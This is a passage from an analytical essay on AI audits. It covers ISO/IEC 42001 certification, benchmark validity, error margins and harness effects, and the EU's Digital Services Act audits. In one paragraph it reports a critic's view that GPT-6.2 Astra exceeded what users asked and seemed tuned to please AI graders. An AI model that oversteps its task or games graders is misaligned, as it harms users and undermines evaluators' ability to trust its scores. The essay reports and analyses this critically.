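Certification therefore has detailed, AI-specific rules for auditors, which other AI audits lack, but these rules are for auditing an organisation. Auditors need to understand AI to judge the client's processes, and *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) points out that their verdict does not validate the safety or security of the AI system itself.

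### What AWS's customers can conclude

AWS announced its certificate in November 2024. It covered four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models
- Amazon Q Business, an assistant for company staff
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text

AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings", according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

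A customer can conclude that an independent auditor examined how AWS manages these services and, a year later, found no failure to meet the standard in what it checked. The customer cannot tell from the certificate how many words Transcribe gets wrong on a noisy phone line, whether it does worse with some accents, or how often a model on Bedrock gives dangerous advice. The auditors may have seen AWS's own test records, but the standard sets no required score and the certificate lists no results. Bologa likewise says that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

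Patil writes that the audit also gives customers more assurance about their own ability to build AI applications responsibly on AWS. That assurance is only indirect, because the auditors examined AWS and not its customers. The same post refers to "AWS services that are certified", which readers could easily take to mean that Transcribe itself had passed a test. To prevent this kind of misreading, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification documents to state that they do not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

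A certificate also does not establish whether a company complies with the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. A separate European standard, EN 18286, is meant to help with compliance.

### Certificates that cover model development

Nobody seems to have a reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The usual source, the ISO Survey, covered 16 standards in its 2024 edition and counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, according to GlobalSTD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024 EN* (2025), but it did not cover ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

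Certificates differ greatly in scope, which even an exact total would not show. Oracle obtained certification for several management systems, including one for its cloud AI services and another for its health services. ServiceNow's certificate covers only the management system behind ServiceNow AI, which includes products that run on other companies' models.

Some certificates cover the development of AI models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked up two in a public register. Anthropic's covers its Claude models, their deployment, and the research and development that supports them. OpenAI's covers the development and deployment of its models and products. Schellman, a certification body with US accreditation, issued both. It also certified IBM as the developer of the open Granite models.

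Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring". A certificate can support the claim that the company has a process for testing its models, but outsiders would need the test results to know how the models behave.

Customers would also need the statement of applicability to know what the auditors checked. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its statement, though the version numbers and dates are known. Customers can't see which of the 38 controls either company left out, or why, whereas the bank in the pump example could read the distributor's counting rule.

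Bodkin and colleagues note that in 2026 both companies had high-profile incidents involving models they had not released to the public. These incidents do not prove that either certificate was undeserved, because no management system prevents every failure, and part of its purpose is to make sure that the company investigates and corrects those that occur. But they are a reason not to treat a certificate as a guarantee of how a model will behave.

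### Conforming requirements and strong practices

A company conforms whether it meets a requirement barely or well. Surve and colleagues tried to measure this difference. They divided Clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions, one for each requirement. They invented a company, Meridian Robotics, which develops and operates a fleet of autonomous mobile robots, and wrote a set of documents for an assessor to examine.

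Meridian is good at conventional safety. It has an independent emergency stop and has validated its robots' stopping distances. It manages AI less well. It does not monitor how well its models perform in service, and it has not fully checked a supplier's perception model. Its management system also leaves out the network that carries stop commands to the robots.

Meridian met 143 of the 159 requirements (89.9%). It had eight minor nonconformities and seven major ones, and it satisfied the remaining requirement but could handle it better.

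The assessor also scored each practice from 0 to 4 on five scales. Two measured how well Meridian had documented and implemented the practice. The other three covered monitoring, improvement, and coordination between the parts of the company and the robot that the practice involved. A practice needed an average of at least 2.5 on these three scales for a "high assurance" rating. Only 49 of the 143 conforming requirements (34.3%) qualified.

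The authors recalculated the result under four other definitions.

| Definition of high assurance | Conforming requirements that qualified |
|---|---|
| Average of three scales at least 2.5 (main definition) | 49 (34.3%) |
| Average of three scales at least 2.25 | 63 (44.1%) |
| Average of three scales at least 2.75 | 32 (22.4%) |
| Average of three scales at least 2.5, with no score below 2 | 43 (30.1%) |
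| Average of all five scales at least 2.5 | 66 (46.2%) |

A synthetic company can show that the method works from start to finish and that one verdict of "conforming" can cover practices of very different strength, but not how common weak practices are in real certified companies. The same people created the evidence, the scales and the cut-offs, and the scales demand more than conformity does, so some gap between conformity and the scores was almost inevitable. The alternative definitions change the cut-offs but not the underlying scores, and the study did not test whether other assessors would give the same scores.

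Meridian would not have received a certificate either, at least until it corrected its seven major nonconformities. The 89.9% describes a company that would have failed its audit, so the study does not show that only a third of a certified company's practices are sound.

The assessor linked 127 of the 159 questions to governance of the whole system and only 32 to a particular technical layer, such as sensing or control.

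The paper also applies the questions to a real accident. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The taxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. Investigators later found deficiencies in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident.

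Public documents contained enough information to answer only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers showed nonconformities. This ratio is not a fair measure of Cruise, because accident reports focus on failures and rarely describe routine work that went well. The 108 unanswered questions give some idea of how much a certification auditor, who can ask for internal records, might learn that the public cannot.

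Two of the nonconformities show what the method adds. One concerned Cruise's communication and disclosure, and the other concerned the taxi's decision to pull over. Both were major, so a plain list of audit results would have rated them equally and shown little else about them. The method assigned the first to governance and the second to the vehicle's decision-making software, where engineers would need to test the control logic.

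The Cruise case cannot show whether certification would have prevented the accident. ISO/IEC 42001 was published two months later, and the paper's questions were applied after it was known what had gone wrong.

### The case for certifying the organisation

The Cruise case does support one argument for management systems, that they cover work that product tests cannot assess. Engineers could have tested whether the taxi's sensors detected a person underneath it, but no test of the taxi would have shown how the company's managers would report an accident to regulators. Product tests also cannot show who may stop a release, how a company checks its suppliers or what happens to complaints.

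Management systems also outlast any one version of a model. When the hiring vendor replaces its model, the old test results no longer apply, but the vendor's procedure for deciding whether a new model is ready still does. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 emphasises systems that continue to learn and so change their behaviour during use.

Certification fits easily into what many companies already do. Companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate run internal audits, management reviews and corrective actions, which they can extend to AI. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told Bologa that standards had provided structure while rigid laws lagged behind the technology. Bologa expects large companies to manage both ISO certification and the new European standard, but thinks small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

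There is little evidence so far that certification makes AI systems behave better. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, in logistics and in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after companies adopted the standard. Reputation and trust could improve even if the AI systems stayed the same.

A company can also keep following a procedure after it has lost much of its value. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company could require a human to approve every change and keep perfect records of the approvals, even if the approvers no longer understood the code. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check that management processes exist, but the standard does not address whether staff understand what they are building. Bodkin and colleagues propose separate audits in which developers must explain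 their work without AI.

ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to reuse a company's management-system certificate, which saves auditors from repeating the same work. The scheme would still need its own way of testing the product.

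## What a benchmark score establishes

Benchmarks test the product, so their results describe its behaviour directly. For instance, anyone with a few hundred noisy phone calls and correct transcripts could measure how often AWS's Transcribe gets words wrong.

Suppose a transcription tool gets 450 of 500 test recordings right, scoring 90%. The tester has observed those 450 successes directly, but people who quote the score usually want to claim something wider, such as that the tool is accurate. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key, so evaluators infer the reasoning from the matches.

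### From test items to a score

A benchmark score depends first on which items the evaluators choose. If the transcription test has 400 studio recordings and 100 phone calls, and the tool gets 95% of the studio recordings and 70% of the calls right, it scores 90% overall. With 250 of each, the same tool would score 82.5%. Bean and colleagues give a real example, AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how accurately the model calculates with larger numbers.

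The answers in the key also have to be right, because a wrong key costs a model the point for a correct answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

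A score can also depend on the prompt and the tools. On FrontierMath, a model can write and run Python code, but each run is limited to 30 seconds. The model has to submit an answer after 660,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and the session ends at 1,000,000. A model that needed 45 seconds for one calculation might fail a problem it could have solved with a longer time limit.

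Settings can matter even more. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, scores 44–52% on the 500 problems of MATH-500 with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off, which is the default. With thinking switched on, the model scored 7.9%, and on 93% of the problems it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then edited a tiny fraction of the model's weights and raised that score to 48.1%, a sixfold increase that only brought it into the range the unedited model reaches by default. Evaluators also decide how much randomness to allow in a model's answers, and whether to count one attempt, the average of several or the best.

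Benchmarks can use a fixed rule, a person or another AI model to score answers. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring, 17.1% used an AI judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would mark "twenty dollars" wrong if the transcript had "$20". An AI judge can allow for such differences, but it also makes mistakes, and a different judge may rank the models differently.

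Human graders can look for several qualities at once. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, but the reviewers thought only four of its solutions cited earlier work adequately. First Proof also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they could not solve. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, a system with seven right and three wrong would get the same total as one with four right and six blanks.

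Finally, someone has to combine the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, merges many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored highest overall, at 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A company that chose a coding assistant by the overall ranking would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

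### The value of a test that others can repeat

Evaluators can publish all these choices so that other people can run the test again. Somebody outside the project discredited the Qwen claim this way, by re-running the unedited model with one setting changed. Customers of a certified company cannot repeat the certification audit to check its result.

A fixed test also prevents selective reporting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce when AI systems solve open mathematics problems but not when they fail, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. They call an announced solution "a numerator without a denominator". It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. On a benchmark, every model attempts the same problems with the same budget, and the evaluators report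 all the results. Adamczewski and Bloom think this deals with every complaint except the one about earlier literature.

A benchmark with published software, settings and scoring rules probably comes closer to meeting ISAE 3000's test of reliability than anything else auditors have for AI behaviour. A practitioner could check a claim such as "90% on these 500 recordings, with these settings".

### The margin of error

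If a system gets a proportion *p* of *n* items right, and the items are a random sample from some larger pool, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the transcription tool, *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 500, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.34 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, on either side of the score, from about 87.4% to 92.6%. If testers drew many such samples and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true success rate on the whole pool. Halving the margin would take four times as many recordings.

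Suppose a competing tool scores 92% on the same test. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points, so a 2-point lead would be weak evidence that the competitor is better. But both tools were tested on the same recordings, so the tester can look at the ones that only one tool got right. If there are 20 of these and the competitor got 15 of them right, the evidence is stronger, because two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

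Most benchmark papers skip this arithmetic. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The interval is also easy to misread. In AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the items in the benchmark from "generalized accuracy" on the wider pool. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report finds that evaluations often confuse the two. If the transcription tool always produced the same transcript from the same recording, its accuracy on the 500 recordings would be exactly 90%, with no margin of error. The 2.6-point margin would apply only to recordings it had not been tested on. NIST proposes a statistical model that can also estimate each item's difficulty and how much different sources contribute to the variation in results. In tests on 22 leading models and three common benchmarks, NIST found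 that this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression.

No formula of this kind can correct for a badly chosen sample. The formula assumes that the 500 recordings resemble the ones the customer cares about, and the score does not show whether they do. If a call centre used the transcription tool only for phone calls, the tool would get 70% right, far below the bottom of the interval.

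Leaked test data can distort a score in a similar way. Suppose the tool's developer had trained it on 150 of the 500 recordings, perhaps by accident, and it got all of those right. Its score on the other 350 would then be 300 correct, or 85.7%, which is also below the interval. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions were in their training data. They expect leaks even when developers act in good faith. Developers also keep whatever techniques raise the score on a popular test, which has much the same effect over time.

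The usual defence is to keep the items secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that uses blind test data, at first for models that handle both images and text. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the items. The public can read only two of the 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and has to trust Epoch for the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it. Readers cannot rule out from a score that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, though its access does not prove that it did.

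### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize, shows how much the setup can affect a score. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Scores depend on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

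A setup, or harness, is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model saves from its earlier reasoning. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in both harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort.

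| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With no reasoning effort in the adapted harness, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

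In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it considers that they measure different things.

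People still mix up scores from different harnesses. Many reports on GPT-6 Astra's release compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the first score came from the adapted harness and the second from the standard one, and that TNW's own launch story had made the same comparison. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. ARC Prize's own *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in the same column.

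The right score for a customer is the one from the setup that customer will use. A company whose software keeps Astra's reasoning should look at the adapted result, and a company whose software discards it should look at the standard one. An auditor who reported either score without naming the harness would be leaving out how it was measured.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

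Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test qualities such as personality that they could not observe directly. Researchers cannot directly observe reasoning, safety or alignment in AI systems either.

The review by Bean and colleagues is the most thorough look at how designers build and justify benchmarks. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks of language models and found 2,189 matches, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then checked those and kept 445. The reviewers recorded how the designers of each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

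Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the subject had many possible definitions or no clear one. This problem was common in alignment benchmarks, which had targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied at least partly on data chosen because it was easy to get. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model could fail because of bad formatting even when its answer was correct.

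These percentages are less exact than they look. One main reviewer judged each paper, and when a second reviewer also judged 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, and it predates ARC-AGI-3. The finding on statistics is probably firmer, because reviewers are less likely to disagree about whether a paper contains error bars than about whether a definition is contested.

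A benchmark can be valid for one claim and weak for another. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, though leaks have probably raised its scores over time. They are less sure that it is good evidence of "logical reasoning", because its designers did not separate reasoning from reading comprehension.

Researchers can use two criteria to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Convergent validity means that models that do well on one reasoning benchmark, for example, should also do well on another. Discriminant validity means that a benchmark for bias should not simply rank models by their general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both criteria to 56 AI benchmarks.

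A recent result for "alignment", meaning whether an AI system does what its users and designers intend, illustrates the problem. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz thought the same model "seems pretty misaligned". He complained that it often went beyond what users had asked for, and that it seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly. Both descriptions could be accurate, because asking permission to open a patient's file is a different behaviour from sticking to the task. The second complaint is a bigger problem for benchmarks, since many of them use AI graders.

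### How quickly a benchmark wears out

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

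The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. These changes cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points. However, the new version has only 41 private problems, of which a model scoring 97.6% solved 40. The usual formula would put the top of the 95% interval for that score above 100%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from about 87% to 99.6%.

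Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, the best OpenAI score was 70.3% even on the standard harness. ARC Prize does not take a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

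Designers respond with harder tests. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems they tried solved none. Since the problems were open, no model could have memorised the answers, though its training data might have included work that came close.

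Tier 4 went from almost entirely unsolved to saturated in fourteen months, less than half the usual life of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A standard that named it as the test of mathematical ability would have been out of date before the first certificates expired. Saturation matters less when a benchmark sets a minimum requirement. Regulators do not abandon a brake test because every new car passes it, and a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent could stay useful even if all the leading models passed. It would still need new questions occasionally, in case developers had trained their models on the old ones.

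### Attempts to standardise testing

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has tried to standardise the test. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, gives chatbots thousands of hazardous prompts, some of them secret, in twelve categories and grades each chatbot from "Poor" to "Excellent". AILuminate is closer to an accounting rule than most benchmarks are, because it fixes the subject, the method and the grades together. But most of the grades depend on how a chatbot's share of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models. A chatbot could therefore get a lower grade without changing if MLCommons picked safer reference models.

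ISO and IEC are developing standards for how to test AI. They published an overview, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, in November 2025. According to ISO (2025), it applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to identify suitable tests. The next part, on verification and validation, is still listed as a draft. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) presents the series as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001. SGS sells testing and certification, so it has an interest in both, but the description seems fair. The hiring-tool vendor could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its risk management and the new series to choose its tests.

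NIST has concentrated on benchmarks. It invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a voluntary guide to testing language models. NIST acknowledges in the draft that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and it does not appear to have issued a final version. It advises evaluators to define their objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them. The draft focuses on what models can do, and researchers at Princeton objected to this in their comment, *NIST benchmark reliability*. They argued that accuracy is not enough and that NIST should treat reliability as a separate objective. The eight-run test of audit agents is one measure of reliability.

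Government AI institutes have also produced joint guidance through NAAIMES, their international network for AI measurement and evaluation. Its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026), published in July, refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing AI agents. It does not cover deliberate attempts to break a system's safeguards, the design of new evaluations, or the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed it could run a benchmark properly and report a score of 90%, but the document would not help them judge whether 90% was good enough for a hospital or a call centre.

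## AI audits already required by law, and what they have found

A law can require an audit before anyone has agreed how the audited system should behave. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what people see. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. There are now enough audit reports under both laws for outsiders to study.

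### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's audit duty applies to online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and its list includes Facebook, TikTok, AliExpress and Wikipedia. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A newly added service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish. The first report on ChatGPT should therefore be due around December 2027.

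Under Article 37, each service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give it access to all relevant data. The auditor must have technical expertise and experience in risk management. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, it must recommend specific measures. The service must publish the audit report.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which uses much of the vocabulary of ISAE 3000. Auditors need reasonable assurance, stated criteria, a materiality threshold and sufficient, reliable evidence. For each legal duty they reach a conclusion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The rules on assurance and evidence do not name ISAE 3000, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) points out that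 the first audit reports do.

The regulation provides less guidance on criteria. Each platform must tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the criteria on them. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", according to the regulation's preamble. The pump distributor also wrote its own counting rule, but the practitioner had to decide whether the rule suited the bank before accepting the work.

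Auditors must always test a platform's internal controls, but they have to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider such tests necessary.

Brown, whose firm BABL AI helped lobby for this design, argues that experience has shown it to be right. Brown says accounting firms handled procedural questions well but lacked criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved.

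### What the auditors concluded

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The platforms published those reports in late 2024 and a second round a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 23 services in the second round, though KPMG did some of the audits itself.

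The conclusions on individual duties were 79% positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, about the same proportion as before, mainly because failing one duty is enough to result in a negative opinion.

The results varied greatly from duty to duty.

| Duty in the second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative or no conclusion |
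|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind a risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Assess the risks the service poses to society | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Take measures to reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 26% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 62% |

Auditors had little trouble with the first duty, because they only had to check whether a document was on file. The last duty is also fairly easy to check. An auditor can look up when someone reported a post, when the platform replied and whether the reply explained how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43% of services received a negative conclusion, up from 15% a year earlier. These findings support Brown's view that auditors can check procedures.

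The two duties on risk produced far more comments. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a measure. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none of them said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what counts as critical.

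No service received a negative conclusion on recommender systems, the algorithms that select posts and videos for each user. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of services had failed, depending on the duty. But these duties mostly concern what platforms tell users and which settings they offer, and KPMG found that many platforms still said too little about how their algorithms weigh different factors.

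KPMG's percentages may exaggerate the change in Wikipedia's results. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round and had the largest share of negative conclusions in the second. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article. KPMG also found that auditors were inconsistent in disclosing how they had tested each duty.

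### How auditors judged the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared EY's first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's report on TikTok. They chose three duties that involve algorithms and recorded the evidence each auditor cited.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes over the whole period |
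| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
| Use no sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target ads | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested that the system blocks ads with banned keywords |

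Auditors checked compliance with the same sentence of law in quite different ways, even within EY. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not establish something, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims that had no supporting statistics. If this is typical, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who say little about the limits of their work.

Four reports are too few to show that it is typical. KPMG audited only TikTok in this sample, so the comparison cannot show whether KPMG was stricter or TikTok was less compliant. The researchers had only the public versions of the reports, and EY may have put its accuracy figures in a confidential annex.

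The table's last row shows what the auditors could miss. An advertiser barred from targeting people with diabetes might still reach many of them by targeting an interest in sugar-free recipes. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine who saw the ads, because neither a list of permitted categories nor a keyword filter would reveal it.

Platforms' own explanations can mislead too. Solarova and colleagues cite research using TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checked that TikTok provided explanations would have missed the error.

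Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces much of the audits' weakness to their criteria. In its Facebook audit, EY copied the text of the law and, where available, added "management's definition" of the vague terms. Facebook defined a timely answer to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

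An auditor that has not interpreted a legal requirement can miss an obvious failure to meet it. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not depend on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that this choice did not persist on Facebook and Instagram, but the auditor, EY, did not raise the problem. Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

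EY also stated in its reports that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems because algorithms may not work consistently or precisely. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Holznagel considers that unreliability a reason to test the algorithms.

Holznagel argues that the law is the criterion, so auditors must say what it means. Auditors can fairly reply that the Commission's regulation directs them to base their criteria on the platforms' benchmarks. If every firm interpreted the law for itself, audits might become sharper but harder to compare. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, already found that the value of a first-round audit depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined key terms. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective, but thinks the competing interpretations would help people reach a consensus.

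One auditor went further: FTI Consulting, a firm outside the Big Four, which X (formerly Twitter) hired. FTI ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were in clear language. It disclosed the benchmark it used, so readers could see what X had to achieve, even if they disputed the choice of test.

The evidence strongly supports Brown's claim that criteria for algorithmic behaviour were missing, but gives weaker support to the claim that procedural audits worked. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices, although checking published figures should be familiar work for an accounting firm. The auditors also left out some of the most important duties.

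### Open investigations and a change of auditor

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first Facebook audit. It said it could not obtain enough evidence because the Commission was investigating Meta and might hold significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had recommended withholding a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

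The auditors' stated reason is coherent, since ISAE 3000 does not allow a conclusion without sufficient evidence. But Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because it is under investigation, and notes that EY reported full cooperation from Meta. Skipping these duties also removes the independent check where the regulator already suspects a problem.

FTI did not follow it. The Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023, but FTI still reached negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced risks. Among other things, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but it did not produce that assessment.

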